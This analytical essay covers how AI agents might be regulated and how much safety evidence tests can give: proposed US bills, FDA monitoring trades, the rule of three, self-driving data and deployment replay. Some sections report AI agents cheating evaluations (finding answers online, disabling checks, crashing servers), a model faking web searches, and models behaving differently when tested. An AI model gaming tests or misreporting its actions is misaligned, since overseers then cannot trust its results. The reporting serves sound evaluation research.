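Outside regulated fields such as medicine, American law does not require approval for an AI agent or the model inside it. Several bills would change that for models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revision with two proposals from the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

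| Proposal | Who would examine models | When | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Continuing assessments | Suspend or restrict a model by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release | Refuse the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal or external deployment | Block release |
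| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Periodically | Ask a federal court to block release or use |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because it keeps a model off the market if the regulator cannot tell whether the model is safe. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the same model unless the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. This difference matters most when there is little evidence about a model's safety, as is usual with a new model. Senators have discussed a compromise that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

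The SAFE draft is the only one of the three December proposals with a Republican sponsor. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, but most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, which is a long time at the present pace of AI development. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

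The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, argues that neither the evaluation methods that approval would need nor a body of certified assessors exists yet, and that building them will take years. It also warns that Congress might override state laws first and leave a gap. This is a good reason to keep state laws in force in the meantime, but a weaker reason to give up on approval, because the FDA's demand for evidence helped to create the expertise that drug regulation now relies on. The FRONTIER Act would draw on private expertise by licensing verifiers, but only those that are technically qualified and independent of the AI industry. The idea came from a group called Fathom. One of its members complains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies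 almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

Approval may also entrench large firms, which can afford the paperwork. The AI Now Institute concedes that regulatory hurdles have hindered competition between firms the FDA regulates. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by varying its requirements with the developer's size. According to PolicyRisk, another bill tracker, only "very large" developers, those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, need the licensed verifiers. A second tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reports that developers in that tier would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Smaller developers of frontier models would mainly have to publish reports on their models and report incidents.

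These thresholds protect start-ups, but they are based on the developer's size and the computation used in training, so they are a poor measure of what an agent is allowed to do. A small company that gave another company's model control of a hospital's payments would probably have no obligations under them.

### Anthropic's draft and the Illinois law

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could not block an invoice agent over the risk of misdirecting $900 million through ordinary errors, because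 the damage would be too small and the cause would not be one of these three. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk that met the bill's criteria. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why the Commerce Department would find it hard to block a model under the draft bill. The department would have to make its own detailed case in federal court, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie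 Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Involving a court has some merit, because an agency with the power to refuse a product could use it for political reasons. Hashim thinks the draft is the work of a company that a capricious executive branch has already targeted. He also prefers its provisions on security and on models that escape containment to those in the FRONTIER Act. But courts could protect developers just as well by reviewing a regulator's refusal afterwards, and developers would still have to prove safety. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

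Illinois has gone further than Congress with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit is much weaker than approval, since a model could be in use for months before an auditor looked at the company. The audits may also never begin, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override SB 315. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

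## The case for early release with close monitoring

Test suites and outside approval both put most of the effort before release, which supporters of early release think is a mistake. A premarket study measures one version of a product in one test population, and Innolitics points out that the manufacturer freezes that version months before launch. An agent's developer may have replaced the underlying model by the launch date.

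Real use also turns up failures that nobody thought to test for. One supplier might send its invoices as photographs of a screen, and another might change its name after a merger, halfway through an order. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is also no widely accepted standard for judging whether an agent's tests are adequate, so teams decide for themselves on each project. In open-source agent projects, only about 7–8% of tests deal with security, performance, privacy and similar requirements. The paper recommends better testing, but a critic of long premarket reviews could reply that a regulator can't sensibly demand adequate tests before anyone knows what would count as adequate.

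### What delay costs

While a product is being tested, people who would have benefited from it go without it. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in 1973. He found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, and concluded that the law did patients more harm than good. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, since new drugs became rarer in Britain too. The thalidomide case, which led to the 1962 law, shows that delay can also prevent harm. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

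Regulators have reason to pay more attention to bad approvals than to late ones, because the victims of a bad approval can be identified and may sue, but nobody can say which patients an earlier approval would have saved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

People who can't get a reviewed product may also turn to one that nobody has reviewed. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because companies prefer to wait until the rules are clear. In one survey, nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used a model for their mental health, and commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority.

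Suppose that clerks get 20 in every 10,000 invoice payments wrong and the agent would get ten wrong. At 10,000 invoices a day, delaying deployment for a six-month trial would allow about 1,800 mistakes that the agent would have avoided. That is true only if the agent is better than the clerks, and the main purpose of the trial is to find out whether it is. If the agent were worse, the delay would have prevented mistakes. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason to shorten a trial once early results are favourable, but not a strong reason to skip it.

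### The trade the FDA floated

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after sale. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the reasoning is that a premarket evaluation probably can't capture everything a device with variable outputs will do, and that the device may change afterwards, sometimes because another company has updated the foundation model inside it.

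In periodic re-benchmarking, the manufacturer repeats the premarket tests at intervals and compares the scores with thresholds set in advance. This should reveal changes in the device, including any the model's maker introduced without notice, but not changes in the world, because the test cases stay the same. If fraudsters invented a new kind of forgery, for example, the invoice agent could pay the forged invoices and still score 99.9% on the tests.

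Sampled review can find failures of that kind. Clinicians independent of the manufacturer examine a sample of real inputs and outputs, and accountants could do the same for the invoice agent. But this review is slow to find rare errors. If ten of a day's 10,000 payments were wrong and the accountants checked a random 100, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten.

Drift detection means watching for signs that performance is getting worse because the users, the data or the model's components have changed. Software could raise an alarm if invoices from new suppliers doubled in a week, or if the agent suddenly referred half as many invoices to the accounts department. Software can check every case for some of these signs, because no one needs to know the right answers first. When an alarm goes off, a person still has to find out whether the change matters. The FDA also asks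 whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

Innolitics proposed a similar trade at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. It says manufacturers like the trade because they have to pay for a premarket study before the product earns anything, which can bankrupt a company, while they can cover the ongoing cost of monitoring from sales. Innolitics argues that the FDA would also gain, because it would receive more evidence in total and the checks would continue for as long as the product was in use.

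The FDA would benefit from this bargain only if manufacturers did the monitoring. Innolitics says any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway, but device companies were much less enthusiastic when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use. According to MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed said that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could harm both safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that AI models which don't change by themselves might not need postmarket monitoring. Hospitals and surgeons supported monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it, and the American Hospital Association warned that some rural hospitals may not have the staff. Those comments came before the FDA offered anything in return, so companies might accept stricter monitoring in exchange for a lighter review. If they got a lighter review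 and the monitoring rules they wanted in 2025, the FDA would have less evidence before sale and no more afterwards.

Who should do the monitoring is also unsettled. The FDA has asked how to share it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies, according to Arnold & Porter. CTA, the consumer technology trade association, acknowledges that few established protocols exist for who should monitor generative AI in healthcare, or how. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said that the agency alone can't oversee AI after it is sold. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, cites his remark in support of a more cautious plan, which would keep the premarket evaluation and add inspections of devices in use, but only where there are objective concerns about the consistency of a device's outputs.

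Lenz, writing on a blog run by FDA lawyers, notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before. Under its guidance on weighing benefits and risks for PMA and De Novo devices, data collected after sale may allow the agency to authorise a device when questions about its effectiveness remain. But in her firm's experience, the FDA "has, in reality, been reluctant to adopt this trade-off". She doesn't give a reason, but an obvious one is that if the agency relaxed its premarket demands before it had the legal power to enforce the monitoring, it would have little more than the company's promise. The older guidance also covers only doubts about whether a device works, while the 2026 paper covers the whole balance of benefit and risk.

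### Letting courts, insurers and resilience do the work

Some critics of an "FDA for AI" would go further and require no permission from a regulator. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has argued for "permissionless innovation" since the 2010s, would let companies release new technology by default and would handle harms afterwards through the courts and existing consumer law. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict how an agent will fail. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for faults, and it knows its product better than any regulator does.

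Insurers could turn that expected cost into rules. An insurer covering misdirected payments might charge less if the agent had a $5,000 limit, or refuse cover unless somebody phoned each supplier that changed its bank details. But insurers set prices from past claims, and a new agent has none. They could also face many claims at once, because a trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on every copy.

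American medical device law already links review to liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many injury claims under state law. Manufacturers that use the lighter 510(k) route generally don't have this protection, under a 1996 decision by the same court. A similar bargain would be sensible for AI agents, with developers accepting more exposure to lawsuits in return for a lighter review.

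Liability has gaps, however. Someone has to notice the harm, prove which of the companies behind the agent caused it, and find a defendant who can pay. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can't pay a $50 million judgment, so the threat of one gives it too little reason to be careful. No company could pay for a true catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, and that developers of dangerous systems carry insurance.

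Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also see limits to liability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that regulators can't reliably identify AI's risks before deployment, and they prefer to build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They would put many defences outside the AI system, where they work whatever the source of the attack. For example, a bank that checks whether the name on an account matches the supplier stops a bad payment whether a clerk or an agent ordered it. These defences are worth building under any system of approval, but they can replace approval only if institutions have time to build them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. If agents spread faster than that, banks and other institutions may not have the defences ready when they need them.

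### How staged release works

Staged release is a compromise between a long trial and an immediate launch. The developer starts with few users and narrow permissions, and extends both as evidence comes in. For the first month, the invoice agent might only prepare payments for clerks to send. It might then make payments of up to $500 by itself at three companies, but only to suppliers already on file. If an audit after three months found few mistakes, most of which the companies had already noticed, the developer could raise the limit to $5,000 and add 50 more customers. Payments to new accounts would come last. At each stage the developer would need to decide in advance which results would justify the next step and which would send the agent back a step, because otherwise the expansion will tend to follow the sales plan.

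The FDA is trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. The agency says manufacturers of digital devices for chronic conditions can ask it not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect and share data from real use. Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy, says the pilot will take up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA can attach conditions to each device, such as labelling and record-keeping. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI agent that talks to patients by phone. A company may be able to charge for its device during the pilot, which would help it pay for gathering evidence. But Morgan Lewis (2025) warns that the leniency may be temporary and that the FDA will probably want participants to obtain authorisation eventually.

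Early stages provide little evidence about some dangers. Professional fraudsters may ignore an agent that can pay only $500 but target it once the limit reaches $50,000. Rare events also take longer to appear at a small scale. If one invoice in 10,000 is forged, an agent that handles 100 invoices a day would encounter a forgery only about once every 100 days.

### Which agents qualify

The case for early release holds only if people can see, report and undo failures, and if few failures happen before someone corrects the fault. The damage from a fault is roughly the number of decisions a day, times the failure rate, times the average loss, times the number of days until someone stops it. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a day and misdirects one payment in 1,000, at an average loss of $2,000, loses $20,000 a day. The company loses $60,000 if it stops the fault after three days and $1.8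 million if it takes 90. If the agent were limited to 100 invoices a day and $500 per payment, the same fault would cost at most about $4,500 over 90 days.

| Agent | Can people see the failure? | Will someone report it? | Can anyone undo it? | Will there be few before correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts customer emails | Yes, the wrong team gets the message | Yes, staff complain | Yes | Usually |
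| Pays known suppliers up to $500 | Yes, in the monthly accounts | Usually | Often, since the company knows who has the money | Yes |
| Pays any account, without a limit | Perhaps only after months | Eventually | Rarely | No, a fraudster can repeat the trick |
| Approves loans | Often not | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for strokes | Hard to tell from the stroke itself | Not reliably | No | Only with very few patients |

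Monitoring easily misses one kind of mistake the loan agent makes. A bank can count the borrowers who don't repay, but it never learns which of the applicants the agent refused would have repaid. Medical devices cause similar harms. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, told the FDA that patients experience an AI device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care, little of which appears in the usual reports.

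An agent's failures can also be hard to notice. Ordinary software often stops with an error message, but an agent can make a bad decision early on and continue for dozens of steps before the result looks wrong. Huo and colleagues recommend recording the agent's whole trajectory (its reasoning, its tool calls and their results) because many failures show up nowhere else. These records make failures easier to trace if someone reads them.

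Developers can change some of the answers in the table by redesigning the agent. If the invoice agent held every payment to a new account for 24 hours and notified the supplier at its old address, many frauds would become visible and reversible. A stroke patient can't wait 24 hours for a clot-dissolving drug, so there should be much stronger evidence for an agent that starts such treatment before it treats its first patient.

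## What a passed test can and cannot show

Tests provide only limited evidence of how safe an agent is. If the invoice agent handles 1,000 test invoices without a mistake, it may be perfect, or it may make mistakes so rarely that none has appeared yet.

If the agent gets a fraction *p* of invoices wrong, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails 1% of the time would almost never get through 1,000 invoices without a mistake. One that fails 0.1% of the time would do so in about 37% of attempts. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

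(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%. At 10,000 invoices a day, the agent could make up to 30 wrong payments a day and still have had a reasonable chance of passing, so a company that relies on the tests alone can't rule out that many. The agent will probably make fewer. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, gives a best estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), or about ten a day.

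### When tests are enough

If a wrong payment costs $20 on average, 30 a day cost $600, which a company with 10,000 invoices a day would hardly notice. If the average is $50,000, they cost $1.5 million a day, even though the test results are the same.

This suggests that tests alone are enough to justify deployment when the number of decisions, times the upper bound on the failure rate, times the loss per failure, is tolerable. If an agent makes *V* decisions a day, each failure loses *L*, and the developer can tolerate losing *T* a day, the developer needs about 3*VL*/*T* trials without a failure. At 10,000 decisions a day, a company that could accept losing $1,000 a day would need 600 such trials if each mistake cost $20, and 1.5 million if each cost $50,000.

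| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong payments a day, at most | Daily loss at $20 each | Daily loss at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | 600 | $12,000 | $30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | $600 | $1.5 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $20 | $50,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days | $0.20 | $500 |

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million requires three million trials without a failure. If a clerk needed two minutes to prepare and check each test invoice, that would be 100,000 hours of work, or about 50 years for one person working full-time. Software could generate the invoices much faster, but somebody would then have to show that they resembled real ones.

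An average can hide the expensive mistakes, so the company should apply the rule separately to each kind of payment. If only 40 of the 1,000 test invoices involved a new bank account, the bound for new accounts would be about 7%, however well the agent did on the other 960.

A developer who demands a perfect score can also reject a good agent. Suppose again that clerks get 20 in 10,000 payments wrong and the agent gets ten wrong. To show that the agent is better than the clerks, the developer could require 1,500 trials without a mistake, since 3/1,500 is 0.2%, but the agent would have only a 22% chance of passing. A test of 10,000 invoices that allowed up to 12 mistakes would support the same claim, and the agent would pass it about four times in five. With a larger test, the developer is therefore less likely to reject a good agent and also less likely to accept a bad one.

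Evaluations should count harmful failures, which may differ from failures to finish the task. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, has a category called "dangerous success", in which the new service works but the agent has damaged an existing one. The paper puts the acceptable chance of such damage at about one in 100,000 and finds no current system close to that limit. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without damage to show that an agent meets it.

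### Lessons from aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Civil aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and one safety processor for urban trains had a target a thousand times stricter. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software met such targets.

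If a program has run for some number of hours without failing, an observer with no earlier evidence about it should give it an even chance of running for that many hours again before its first failure. To give it even odds of running another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly, because engineers find the frequent faults early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers ran the software and fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Data from some other large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years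 of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so tests run before a repair are weaker evidence of the software's reliability afterwards.

Littlewood and Strigini considered three other kinds of evidence: the developer's record on earlier products, running several independently written versions together, and mathematical proof. They concluded that each helps somewhat but that none brings such extreme targets within reach. A proof, for example, applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

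Their most useful suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. Similarly, the developer of the invoice agent could run about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and have the bank enforce a payment limit to reduce the losses from any remaining mistakes.

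In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule-of-three calculation to self-driving cars. The US crash death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. For injuries, which are far more common, a few million failure-free miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not show that the cars were safe enough before people began using them, and called for other kinds of evidence and for rules that could change with the technology.

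Ten years later, companies have driven many of those miles, mostly with paying passengers. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had in the same places (about three instead of 50). The total had reached 271 million miles by September (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). These are the company's own figures, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

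Waymo's 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths, because their figure assumes that no one dies and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the record is little evidence of their safety on other roads. Still, the evidence on injuries is strong. Most of it could not have existed before deployment, so Waymo needed other grounds for deploying the cars. The company says it conducts a formal safety review first.

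A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Because no company would build a car without many precautions, the contributor would instead ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The objection is fair, and it also applies to an agent whose developer has limited its permissions and studied its mistakes. But the contributor agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. That earlier confidence needs its own evidence.

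### Do the tests resemble real use?

The rule of three assumes that test cases are drawn from the same population as real ones. Test writers rarely manage this, and they often fill safety tests with difficult cases on purpose. Doing so helps find faults but provides little evidence of how often they will occur in real use.

OpenAI has tried to solve this by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), describe the method:

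1. They take a random sample of conversations that users had with the previous model, after removing identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language models acting as graders count the known kinds.
4. The resulting rates serve as a forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

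The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. The replay's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

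The replay's forecast was much worse for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

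For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were also no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, though they did better in 11 of 20 categories. They had smaller errors in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. The timing weakens the evidence slightly, because the researchers registered forecasts before the release in March, then improved the method and registered new ones in April, before they had seen any of the outcomes. They also later corrected errors in the comparison figures.

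A company that uses such a forecast in its deployment rule should therefore leave a wide margin. If the real failure rate were five times the forecast, a predicted loss of $600 a day would become $3,000, which the company could probably still accept, but a predicted loss of $1.5 million would become $7.5 million.

Even a very large sample can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and auditors may overlook it if it does appear. When Williams and colleagues checked for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit was certain to detect a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. On those assumptions, about 700,000 conversations could rule out only misbehaviour more common than about 2.9 in 100,000, whereas the rule of three alone would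 have given a threshold of 0.4 in 100,000.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the right next step depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since. Connecting the new model to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model imitate the tools. This simulator has access to a record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

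The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a language model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all of it. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. But for the next model, GPT-5.5, the study gives only forecasts, with no real rates to compare them with. Nobody has yet shown that the simulation can predict how a new agent will behave.

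The invoice agent is in some ways an easier case. Its developer could replay last year's invoices, replace the payment tool with one that only records what the agent tried to do, and compare the results with what the clerks paid. Invoices arrive whatever the agent does, so most of the history would stay valid. But the main OpenAI study left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, which make up most of what an invoice agent handles. Any fraud the clerks missed last year would also count as a correct payment in the comparison.

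Even a perfect replay can't represent an attacker who adapts. Once a fraudster finds an invoice that fools the agent, he will send more like it, and the failure rate on real forgeries may rise far above the rate in the test. Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in deployment.

### Passes that should have been failures

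The rule of three also assumes that every pass is a real one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, went back through records of its own evaluations to look for cheating. It counts as cheating any case in which a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents had found several ways to do this:

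- On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, some agents searched the internet for the answers. At least 0.3% of runs succeeded that way.
- On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix faults in real software, some looked up later versions of the code, which accounted for successes in at least 0.1% of runs. Others disabled the checks that would have caught their errors, in at least another 0.2%.
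- On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to exploit a particular security flaw, but some crashed the server with a flood of traffic. At least 4.8% of runs succeeded by this method.

These percentages hardly matter when comparing a model that scores 60% with one that scores 70%, but they matter much more when a developer wants to show that failures are rarer than one in 1,000. Suppose the invoice agent passed all 1,000 tests, but three of the passes were cheats that would have been mistakes in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be about 0.8%, or nearly 80 wrong payments a day instead of 30. If 4.8% of the passes were cheats of that kind, the bound would be about 6%. CAISI's figures are minimums for the coding and hacking tasks it examined, and they don't predict how often an invoice agent would cheat.

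A grader can also miss honest mistakes. If it catches a fraction *s* of failures, the bound after *n* clean trials rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*ns*). If the grader caught 60% of wrong payments, the invoice agent's bound would rise from 0.3% to 0.5%. To estimate *s*, the developer can add known mistakes to the results and count how many the grader finds.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of evaluation runs, with AI tools to help search them. They also recommend closing loopholes and stating in the task what the agent may not do. For the invoice agent, closing loopholes would include keeping the answer key where the agent can't reach it.

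### Repeated runs and independent trials

Repeated runs of the same task are not necessarily independent trials. Suppose a suite contains 100 invoices and the agent handles each correctly ten times. These runs would be 1,000 independent trials if the agent's mistakes were pure chance. But if the mistakes depended only on the invoice, the agent would do the same thing every time, and the suite would contain only 100 trials. The upper bound on the error rate would then be about 3%, or 300 wrong payments a day.

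Real agents are usually in between. A common approximation from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent trials, and the bound is about 1.6%. Adding new invoices would tighten the bound more than repeating the old ones.

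Repeated runs are still useful because they show how an agent is unreliable. Suppose two agents each score 90%, but one fails at random on a tenth of its attempts and the other always fails on the same tenth of the invoices. Over ten runs, the first agent would have only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting a given invoice right every time, while the second would get 90% of the invoices right every time. The company could learn which invoices the second agent gets wrong and send those to a clerk. It couldn't do that with the first agent, since any invoice might go wrong. For this reason, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

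Published results often don't contain enough information for this kind of calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in five to 30 attempts. None of these counts can simply replace *n* in the rule of three. A reported failure rate of 0% may not even mean there were no failures, because a developer that rounds to whole percentages would report 0.4% as 0%.

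Attempts can also build on each other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, the same record of failures can support very different conclusions. The same applies to a fraudster who has to get three requests past the invoice agent: to register a new supplier, to change its bank details and to approve a payment. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of success and he can make 30 requests in total. If every refusal sends him back to the beginning, he has about a 2.5% chance of getting the money. If he keeps his progress, he has about a 59% chance. A developer who tested each request separately would need to know whether a refusal erases earlier progress before it could say how safe the agent was.

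Finally, a developer can get a clean result by trying often enough. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If the developer tried 14 equally unreliable versions, each on fresh invoices, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass. Reusing the same invoices would be worse, because the developer would be adjusting the agent to fit them.

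The remedy is to hold back some cases until the agent is finished. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on business agents, does this with 375 cases from a clinical benchmark. It uses other data to set the rule for which cases the agent may handle alone, and fixes that rule before running the 375. The upper bound on the agent's own error rate uses only the cases it handled alone. If it handled all 375 without a mistake, the bound would be 0.8%. If it passed 275 to a person and handled the other 100 without a mistake, the bound would be about 3%. A developer who changes the agent because of these results needs new cases for the next test.

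## Whether stronger evidence before approval has meant fewer recalls

Medical devices with FDA premarket approval (PMA), which normally requires clinical evidence, have more recalls than 510(k) devices. If that evidence prevents failures, PMA devices should have fewer recalls, other things being equal. The comparison is relevant to AI agents because people who want an agent to prove itself in real use before approval expect this to prevent failures that tests miss.

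*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for 28,556 devices that reached the American market by these two routes from 2008 to 2017. Some devices had been on sale for twelve years by then and others for only two, so the study compared hazards, the rates at which devices not yet recalled had their first recall. The hazard was 2.7 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices. For Class I recalls, the most serious kind, it was 7.3 times as high.

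| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

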